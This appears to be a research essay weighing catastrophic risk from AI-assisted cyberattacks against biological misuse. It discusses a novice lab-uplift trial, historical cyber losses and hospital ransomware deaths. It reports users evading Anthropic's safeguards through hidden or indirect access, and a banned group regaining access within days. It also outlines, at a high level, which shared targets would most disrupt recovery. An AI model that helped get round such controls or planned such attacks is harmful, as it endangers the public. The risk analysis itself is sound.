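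Theft is also easier than disruption to spread over many victims. A thief can copy each victim's data at a different time and find it just as useful, but an attacker who wants to overwhelm repair crews needs the outages to overlap. If he attacks organizations separately, he has to stay hidden in all of them until he is ready. Attacking a shared supplier is simpler, because stopping its service could affect every customer at once.

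No published test or known attack has demonstrated a simultaneous disruption using AI. In the closest case so far, criminals who broke into an energy company said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as the criminals' claim.

### What attackers want

Most people with the skill to attack have reasons to stop short of a catastrophe. Criminals want payment, so they need victims who can still pay. If all 17 organizations in the 2025 extortion case had paid the highest demand, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Ransoms are only part of what an attack costs, but the demands indicate the scale of these crimes. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make smaller targets worth the effort, which would tend to produce more small losses rather than a single enormous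 loss.

States have more skill and money than criminals, but a government that blacked out a rival's cities would have to expect retaliation, possibly by military force, and would lose the access its spies had gained. Even in wartime, an espionage group that Anthropic linked to Russia used AI to steal Ukrainian mail and drone technology, and the company reported no attempt to cause outages. This restraint could end quickly, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. A state preparing for war might want the simultaneous disruption that a criminal would avoid.

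These reasons don't apply to someone who wants destruction for its own sake, or who cares more about a cause than about money or punishment. The activist who attacked European political organizations built a site where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name, and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. He wanted to expose his opponents, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that he wanted to kill anyone. But with AI's help, he ran alone a campaign that would previously have taken a team, and someone who did want to kill people could use the same kind of help.

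Anthropic now considers intent, rather than sophistication, the main difference between criminal groups and state-sponsored ones. If that is right, the risk of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on how many people want one, and neither AISI's tests nor the disclosed attacks provide an estimate of that number. Attackers who don't want a catastrophe could also cause one by mistake, since a criminal who disables a shared supplier to collect a ransom may not know how many hospitals depend on it.

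## From AI biological knowledge to a catastrophic outbreak

A hacker can carry out most of an attack at a keyboard, but someone who wants to start an epidemic has to work with living material. A biological attack generally has six stages. Someone has to want mass death, learn how a pathogen could cause it, obtain the materials, produce the pathogen in a laboratory and release it, after which the infection spreads by itself.

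Language models help mainly with knowledge and planning. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that most of the difficult steps are physical and that an attacker has to succeed at every one. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is less than 1%, so help with a few steps still leaves the odds of success very low.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion, depending on how many steps AI helps with and by how much. If AI raised two of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise only from 0.8% to 1.5%. If it raised all seven, the chance would be about 8%, ten times the starting figure. Attackers can also retry a failed step, and people who are good at one step are often good at the next, so multiplying the separate chances probably makes the task look harder than it is.

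### What models know

Models now outscore most specialists on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used models scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone.

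The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks that people can do on a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The headline result, "4.16 times more accurate", is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On one test of long written answers about virology, novices with models did no better than those without.

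Hindustan Times also reports two results from December 2025. AISI found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for synthesizing microbes. Two scientists at RAND, an American think tank, showed that commercial models could assist with the hardest stage of assembling a known virus's genetic material. A model that helps at the step where most people would fail can raise the risk even if it doesn't help with the others. But both results concern the quality of the models' advice, and specialists who know what to ask may get more from a model than beginners would.

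Specialists who test chatbots for AI companies have found that they can also help plan an attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman got answers to questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts in the article still thought an attack would take significant expertise.

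The companies' reply is only partly convincing, because a model can save someone a long search by combining scattered public facts. But an alarming transcript doesn't show that its reader could carry out the work, and we need laboratory evidence for that.

### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Claude Opus 4 and o3, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

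Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three middle tasks.

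| Outcome | Internet alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main outcome, so that result doesn't suggest that the models did harm. The group with models did better at growing cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended regularly. This is modest evidence, because it was one of several comparisons. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks.

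After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but it probably rules out a tripling. For the core sequence, they used the same model and estimated a gain of only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas compounding the 1.4 gain over three tasks would give 2.7.

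The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect because far fewer participants succeeded than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models; specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the models probably had no large effect, and that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

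The trial was still informative about what novices can do without AI. One of its co-authors writes in an essay published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that people had strongly disagreed about this. The result led several of them to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He warns that such trials may overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside them.

The study may overstate or understate a real attacker's chances of success. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. A real attacker would have to manage all of that and then release the pathogen. But he might also take more than eight weeks, study at home, or get help from an accomplice, which the participants couldn't do.

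### Why the estimates of uplift differ

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He also believed that, without safeguards, models were approaching being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a weapon. This seems to contradict the trial, in which most participants were studying such subjects and used models from the same months.

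The two claims are compatible if they refer to different tasks, because a person can write a much better plan with AI and still fail at the experiment. Amodei mentions "several relevant areas" without describing the tests, whereas the trial's main outcome was a sequence of physical tasks. Hong and colleagues note that earlier studies with human participants mostly tested planning on paper, and that the few hands-on ones, including one by Anthropic, were very small or short.

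The trial's results are also consistent with AI doubling the chance of success on a typical task, though a tripling is unlikely, at least for novices using 2025 models. Even a doubling wouldn't make success likely, since twice the internet group's 6.6% success rate is about 13%, and that is for people who started with a working laboratory.

RAND's result is consistent with the trial's, because RAND's scientists showed that a model could assist with a hard step, while the trial measured whether beginners could get such assistance and use it. Participants often couldn't. Many never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them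 less useful, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Some of the models' advice was also wrong. In the DNA task, they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices had little way of noticing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts for RAND and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the virology test. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they concluded that bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, had held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

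This finding makes the trial less reassuring about current models, because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, whereas a beginner's clumsiness may persist for years. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues studied text, so they have not shown that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed more often. Nobody appears to have published a newer randomized laboratory trial, so the best experimental evidence comes from models that are more than a year old.

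### Whether laboratory skill will remain a barrier

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination or recognize unhealthy cells by sight. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". He thinks much of the difficulty lies in moving from theory to practice.

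In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute how much protection the need for tacit knowledge provides. Drawing on SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of roughly 60 years, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. Relying on attackers' inexperience could therefore be a serious mistake.

The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells using only the internet, although specialists had expected this to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But few people managed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Basic skills seem easier to acquire than many people assumed, but combining several of them is still difficult. SecureBio works on pandemic preparedness, which may incline it towards caution.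 But its argument concerns the simplest attack, while Olvera's covers the whole range of biological weapons, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

In more recent tests, models were also weak at deciding what to do next, a skill that lies between knowledge and handwork. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent saw everything the scientists had known at a certain moment and had to choose the next step. The researchers then compared its choice with the scientists' actual choice on 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the best of the other three agents met 29.6%.

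Those scores are uncertain, because each agent attempted each task only once, and a good scientist might reasonably have chosen differently from the laboratory. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but could not tell which fact mattered. Developers may be able to train that judgment more easily than they could supply missing knowledge, and they have good commercial reasons to try, since it would also speed up drug research.

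In November 2026, OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which describes the tasks, OpenAI argues that existing tests rely on clean images and charts chosen for publication, whereas daily laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

There is less evidence about release than about any other stage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio as saying that researchers understand the operational side of a biological attack less well than the laboratory side. Most evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo succeeded in making sarin for its subway attack but planned the release poorly, according to David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks. Models are already good at some kinds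 of logistics, so AI might help more with release than the laboratory trial suggests, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Five cases of suspicious research

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever begun a biological weapons project by itself. Evidence about how people use AI for dangerous biology is also scarce. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of potential misuse of this kind on its own platform, and believed it was the first company to make such a disclosure.

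| Subject | What Claude did | Why Anthropic was concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A filter blocked a grant application; Claude later edited related documents | The work would make the virus more harmful, at a military institute |
| Bird flu in mammals | Older, weaker models helped with planning and data analysis for weeks | The work could produce a virus with pandemic potential |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Knowledge of how to weaken a virus can also help to strengthen one |
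| Animal venoms | Claude helped build a catalogue and a design program | The same methods could yield painkillers or harmful toxins |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Claude helped with redesign and with progress reports | The researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people wanted to hurt anyone. They were working scientists, and every project had a plausible medical or scientific purpose. All five cases involved hidden or indirect access to Claude, but this is weak evidence of harmful intent because Anthropic does not offer its models in the countries concerned. A scientist there with peaceful aims would also have had to use hidden or indirect access.

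The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain that way, because the researcher was obscuring the work in documents meant for a national research program. But people also keep work secret to protect commercial ideas. Anthropic also points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Even an honest answer from the user might therefore not reveal the work's purpose.

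The title of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is more dramatic than its text, which notes that Anthropic alleges no intent to harm. "Blocked" is also too strong for most of the cases. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Claude had already drafted the orthopoxvirus application, and the chikungunya group regained access within days of its ban. The filter interfered little with the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, the danger its CB-1 level describes, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

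Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It interprets the cases as evidence of significant research with possible military uses by people who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

These cases also provide little evidence about the attackers who dominate the debate. The scientists had training and institutions, and some probably already had dangerous samples, so they could skip the stages that stopped the novices. AI mostly helped them work faster. No published trial has measured how much a model helps a team of experts, and METR's essay describes such a trial as substantially harder to run than one with beginners. A state that built a weapon this way would also have many of the same reasons for restraint as a state considering a cyberattack,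 plus the risk that an epidemic would reach its own population.

### Motive and ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has years of training, discipline and a career to lose, all of which a person who wants to kill strangers at random usually lacks. A model that guided an angry loner through the work over weeks or months would give him a virologist's ability, but he would still lack the discipline and career that restrain a virologist from using it.

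According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. At that rate, roughly 250,000 people have earned these degrees since then. Most of them could not build a weapon, but probably enough of them could to show that ability alone seldom leads to an attack. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes the same point in the article.

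Skilled people do occasionally become killers, though it is unusual. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters, and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs.

The main question is how the people who gain the ability from AI would differ from those who have it now. If AI made a hundred times as many people able to attack, and they were as peaceful as today's biologists, we would expect about a hundred times as many attackers. Amodei expects more, because the new group would include people who had lacked the discipline to acquire the skill.

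He then says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone make, is that bad actors may not want to use AI in this way even when they can. A biological attack could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. It would also take months of patience, which most disturbed people may not have. On this view, people with the motive would not acquire the ability even with AI as a tutor, because they would give up.

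Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and people have already used language models in other kinds of attacks. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has an obvious reason to consider biology, and the protection fails if even one such person carries out an attack.

His reply works better as a reason to prepare than as a forecast, because the motive has to lead to an attack only once, but that could take decades. His point about patient terrorists is stronger, since the objection about months of work doesn't apply to them. But they are rarer than disturbed loners, and they can recruit skilled members, so AI may add less to their ability.

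Amodei writes that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people become able to carry one out. He thinks the risk becomes serious when it adds up over millions of people and several years. That implies a delay between people gaining the ability and a catastrophe, even if models remove the laboratory barrier entirely.

### What keeps biology slower, and for how long

Much of the difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks comes from how quickly the attacker learns. The quick testing that lets developers measure hacking ability also helps attackers, who can run hundreds of attempts in parallel on copies of the target software. A biologist may wait days to discover that an experiment has failed, and may not know why. A working exploit is easy to copy, whereas each new laboratory needs its own materials, equipment and trained staff. Controls on materials, including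 the screening of DNA orders, can add obstacles that a hacker doesn't face.

Criminal income widens the gap between cyber and biological misuse. Hackers can earn money from small attacks, so thousands of people practise and improve with AI every day. Biological attacks offer hardly any comparable income, which keeps the number of skilled attackers low.

The part of the delay that came from missing or incorrect advice is shrinking. Models used to help with individual questions but can now draft an expert's research proposal in an hour, and their advice on the trial's tasks has improved. Biological design tools may also become usable by non-experts. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August that AI had helped compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Using such tools currently takes expertise, but Richard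 Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to operate them for people within a few years and explain the results in plain language.

It is much less clear that the physical part of the delay is shrinking, and it may never have been long for a trained scientist with a laboratory. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, says nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance. A new trial could narrow the uncertainty at fairly low cost, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year. Its example of a larger effect is novices with current models completing the core tasks 15 percentage points more often than novices without them. That result would remove a good part of the case for biology being slower.

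## How large cyber losses get and how far they can be recovered

Some specialists doubt that cyberattacks can do catastrophic harm at all, because they argue that most of the damage is reversible. A company can reinstall its software and restore its data from backups, and its losses largely stop growing once its computers work again. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economics of cyber conflict at the University of Kent, contrasts this with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places in need of physical repair. After a disaster, crews can struggle to reach such places.

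Some cyber harm is permanent. Nobody can take back stolen medical records, and restoring a hospital's computers doesn't bring back a patient who died during the outage. Whether cyber harm has a ceiling therefore depends on how large these permanent losses can get, as well as on how fast systems can be repaired.

### Losses since 1998

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many organizations and cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. The estimates total about $356 billion. The costliest was SoBig, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that did $73 billion of damage in 2003. Twenty-two of the 24 events cost roughly $1 billion or more, which is SB 53's financial threshold, but none reached the $100 billion threshold that the Delphi study and the LEAP panel use.

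Natural disasters cost far more than cyber catastrophes. Johansmeyer cites $320 billion in disaster losses for 2024 alone, nearly as much as 27 years of cyber catastrophes. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a set of slides from Columbia University, puts that year's disaster losses at $635.8 billion, which would make the 27-year cyber total little more than half of one year's disaster losses. The slides also put the physical damage in the first year of the war in Ukraine at about $100 billion. Cyber catastrophes have cost that much in a single year only once, more than 20 years ago.

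Recent events have also been smaller. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of Johansmeyer's total, and no event since 2009 has cost as much as the $14.8 billion average. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, an earlier count published in The Loop, also found that events had become much less severe, though more frequent, with the latest four adding only $5.7 billion.

This decline may be less steep than it looks, because the early losses may be exaggerated. Johansmeyer attributes more than $200 billion in total losses to SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, using estimates that came from the security firm mi2g or agreed with its figures. Other experts accused mi2g of spreading fear. If it did exaggerate, Johansmeyer's main point would be stronger, because the worst cyber events so far would have done even less damage.

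Some of Johansmeyer's figures could also be too low. RAND's estimates for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion, and he used the White House's $10 billion. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, cites about $8 billion for the 2017 WannaCry attack, twice Johansmeyer's figure. Johansmeyer acknowledges these weaknesses and calls his estimate for one 1998 virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Even by the highest of these estimates, each event cost less than $100 billion.

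### How long recovery took

The dollar figures in this table are the ones Johansmeyer selected, before inflation, with other published estimates in brackets.

| Event | Cost | Deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | No reliable figure | None reported | Power back within about six hours |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | $4 billion ($8 billion) worldwide; about £92 million for England's health service | No rise in English emergency departments | Spread stopped the same day; fewer emergency visits into the following week |
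| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10 billion ($3 billion to $57 billion) | None confirmed | About ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its network |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | $1.6 billion, for its owner alone | None confirmed | Weeks for the main services, months for some |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024 | $1.7 billion ($5.4 billion) | None confirmed | Hours for some organizations, about ten days for nearly all machines |

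In Ukraine, attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The utilities sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. These are the best-known blackouts that hackers have caused, and they were short, which supports Johansmeyer's argument. But the attackers left most of the heavy equipment intact, so these cases don't show how long a utility would need to replace it.

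Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on luck. The malware destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the malware arrived.

WannaCry infected 34 of the trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulances. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that these trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients that week and cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The government's much higher estimate consists mostly of £73 million for restoring data and systems. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher limited the damage by activating a kill switch, which stopped the malware from spreading. Ghafur and colleagues call this timing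 fortuitous.

Change Healthcare processed payments between American insurers and the hospitals and pharmacies that billed them, and many of its customers had no quick substitute. The $1.6 billion in the table comes from an April 2024 forecast of the year's loss to UnitedHealth, which owned Change Healthcare. It leaves out losses at the hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid, so the total was probably higher.

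A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Though accidental, the failure is useful evidence of what happens when many organizations lose their computers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many machines one at a time. The update erased no data, and CrowdStrike helped its customers recover. An attacker in control of the same update system could have wiped the disks and given victims good reason to distrust the next update.

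### Scenarios that go beyond the record

Insurers and researchers have modelled much larger losses. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, published one scenario in 2017 with the analytics firm Cyence. According to BetaNews' *How large would the financial losses get*, hackers in this scenario hide malicious code in a cloud provider's software, and the code spreads to customers for a year before crashing millions of computers at once. Fortune (2017) reported that the upper estimate of $121.4 billion would exceed the $108 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina.

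The Cyber Risk Management Project modelled an attack by fictional ransomware, which locks an organization's computers until the victim pays. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* summarizes the result. Johansmeyer describes two other Lloyd's scenarios, one for the American power grid and one for the financial system.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Modelled loss |
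|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, 2017 | Hidden code spreads unnoticed for a year, then activates everywhere | Averages of $4.6 billion to $53 billion, for large to extreme events; up to $121 billion |
| "Bashe" ransomware | 600,000 businesses hit within 24 hours | Almost $200 billion |
| Northeastern US blackout, 2015 | An attack cuts power across the region | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
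| Global financial system, 2023 | A broad attack, with effects around the world for five years | $3.5 trillion |

The largest of these predicted losses is almost ten times the total for all 24 events on Johansmeyer's list. He gives such predictions little credence because the modellers had so few past losses to extrapolate from. Lloyd's also has an interest in persuading companies that they need cover. But a short record can't rule the scenarios out, and Johansmeyer's list ends before the AI models of 2026.

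The assumptions are more informative than the totals. In the Bashe scenario, the average loss is about $330,000 per business, which is within the range of ransoms that one hacker demanded in 2025. The loss per victim is therefore plausible, and the estimate's credibility depends mainly on whether malware could reach 600,000 businesses in a day. The cloud scenario assumes that nobody notices the code for a year, and the financial one assumes that the damage lasts long after the attack. In the blackout scenario, the attackers physically damage generators, which is why the losses are so much higher than in Ukraine.

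### Deaths in hospitals

Cyberattacks rarely kill, but there is good evidence that some have. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, uses records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, to study 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Patients in a hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading. The study instead measures how much larger the difference in death rates was at attacked hospitals than at others in the same state.

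In a draft of the study, the death rate among patients already in hospital when an attack began rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. The published version gives 34 to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the draft, the increase was between 36% and 55% for the 31 most disruptive attacks, in which hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care.

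The draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only days or weeks, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect over a longer period. The rise in hospital deaths is still hard to dismiss, since it was largest where the disruption was worst.

The number of deaths is small. SecureWorld (2024) reports that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, which is less than one death per attack. Paubox, an email company, traces this estimate to an earlier version of the study. The toll is higher if younger patients also died, but probably still on the same scale. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital was "still a really unlikely event", though an attack made it more likely.

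Evidence from Britain on whether WannaCry increased deaths is mixed. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments and acknowledge that mortality is a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. A week or two of disruption is unlikely to explain much of a full-year figure, so those hospitals may have differed from the others in other ways.

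A 2024 cyberattack on a British pathology supplier led to reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The review found 316 patient-level harms in 59 studies and in posts on Reddit. Stroke, cardiac arrest and major trauma patients were especially vulnerable because they can't wait for treatment. Because the review only catalogues harms, it doesn't provide a death rate.

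Repairs can also do harm. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. After a breach, hospitals took 2.7 minutes longer to give suspected heart attack patients an electrocardiogram, and there were up to 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attacks each year. The researchers linked the delays to the hospitals' efforts to fix the breach. Their result is a correlation, and they didn't study ransomware specifically, but it suggests that recovery can harm patients as well as cost money.

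Neighbouring hospitals kept the American toll down. McGlave and colleagues found that they took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, with no increase in their own death rates. But the neighbours were under strain. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose by 15%, waiting times grew, and more patients left without being seen.

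Deaths would therefore probably rise faster than the number of hospitals attacked. The 163 hospitals were about 4% of the American total. If an attack on every hospital had the same average effect, it would kill roughly 1,000 to 1,700 Medicare patients, and probably more, because no unaffected hospital would be left to take the others' patients. A single campaign against 163 hospitals could kill about 50 people, enough to reach the LEAP panel's lower threshold.

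### What limits the damage

Johansmeyer argues that the cost of an attack depends largely on how long important systems are down. Backups shorten an outage, manual operation makes it less harmful, and differences between organizations' systems reduce the number of victims. AI affects each of these differently.

Backups work if attackers can't reach them and the victim has a copy from before the intrusion, but neither is certain. The activist who attacked European political groups sabotaged one victim's backups. Code that stays hidden for a year, as in the cloud scenario, could be in every copy a company has kept. AI weakens this protection considerably by making it easier to find and sabotage backups at many organizations. Even with AI, attackers can't reach a copy that is disconnected from every network, though restoring from such copies can take days.

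AI has less effect on manual operation. Crews in Ukraine could close breakers by hand however skilled the hackers were, and hospitals can write prescriptions on paper. But organizations can't always work manually for long enough. Paubox notes that most American hospitals plan to use paper for hours or a day, whereas recovery from ransomware can take weeks. Organizations may also lose the ability to work manually as they automate more. Keeping that ability costs money, and the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that a firm pays the full cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others.

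Differences between organizations' software limit how many of them one attack can disable, and AI weakens this protection more than any other. Malware that exploits a flaw in one product doesn't work on a competitor's, so an attacker who wanted to disable every hospital or water utility in a country would have to prepare many different attacks, which used to require a large team. With a model that can find flaws and adapt its methods to each network, a smaller team can do the work. The protection was also already limited, because thousands of organizations rely on the same cloud providers, payment processors and security software.

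Companies also depend on the same repair crews. A company that has lost its computers can normally hire outside specialists and borrow equipment, but not when thousands of others need the same help. CrowdStrike's failure strained technicians even though the remedy was known within hours. An attack meant to maximize disruption could target the tools technicians use, such as remote-access software and update servers, so that technicians would have to check or rebuild them before repairing anything else. AI could help attackers choose such targets, but they would still need to break into some well-defended companies.

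An attack that destroyed equipment would most directly undermine the argument that cyber losses are reversible. Large power transformers are often made to order, and replacing one can take more than a year. An attacker would have to make a transformer or generator damage itself despite protective devices, some of which aren't connected to any network, and do the same at many sites. AI has changed this part of the argument least so far, because no disclosed attack has used AI to disrupt real industrial equipment. This could change if models learn enough about particular machines to damage them reliably.

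### What it would take to kill 100,000 people

The biological forecast's threshold of 100,000 deaths is a little above the toll of the median epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's data. Ransomware in hospitals is very unlikely to kill that many. Even if attackers hit every American hospital, the average effect measured so far would have to be 60 to 95 times as large to kill 100,000 Medicare patients. Hospitals' patient numbers also returned to normal within about three weeks of an attack, so attackers would have to keep systems down for much longer.

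A long loss of power or water is a more plausible way to cause so many deaths. Suppose 50 million people live in the affected region and 9 in 1,000 normally die each year, or about 37,500 a month. If the outage doubled the death rate, it would have to last nearly three months to cause 100,000 additional deaths. If it raised the rate by half, it would have to last more than five months. Extreme cold or a lack of clean water could kill people much faster, while evacuation and emergency supplies would save many lives.

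Stolen data or locked computers are unlikely to cause an outage that long. Attackers would probably have to destroy equipment at many sites, or keep breaking into the systems as fast as engineers repaired them. War could provide those conditions, because fighting can keep out repair crews and aid, but the cyberattack would then be only one cause of the deaths.

The $100 billion financial threshold is much easier to reach. A cyberattack would have to cost only about 37% more than Johansmeyer's estimate for SoBig, and it could reach that total without destroying any equipment.

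## Self-spreading computer worms compared with transmissible pathogens

SoBig, the costliest event on Johansmeyer's list, was a worm, so its author did not have to break into each victim's computer separately. Like a pathogen, a worm keeps spreading after the attacker has finished, and it often spreads much faster. This complicates one of the oldest reasons for ranking biological misuse above cyberattack. The remaining differences are mostly in how many hosts one outbreak can reach and how much of the damage people can repair.

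### The spread equation

Let i be the share of susceptible hosts that already have the infection, and let b be the number of others that one infected host would infect per unit of time if nobody else had it yet. The infected share then grows according to

di/dt = b·i·(1 − i)

At the start 1 − i is close to 1, so the number of infected hosts grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/b units of time. Later, more attempts hit hosts that are already infected, and growth slows as the susceptible hosts run out.

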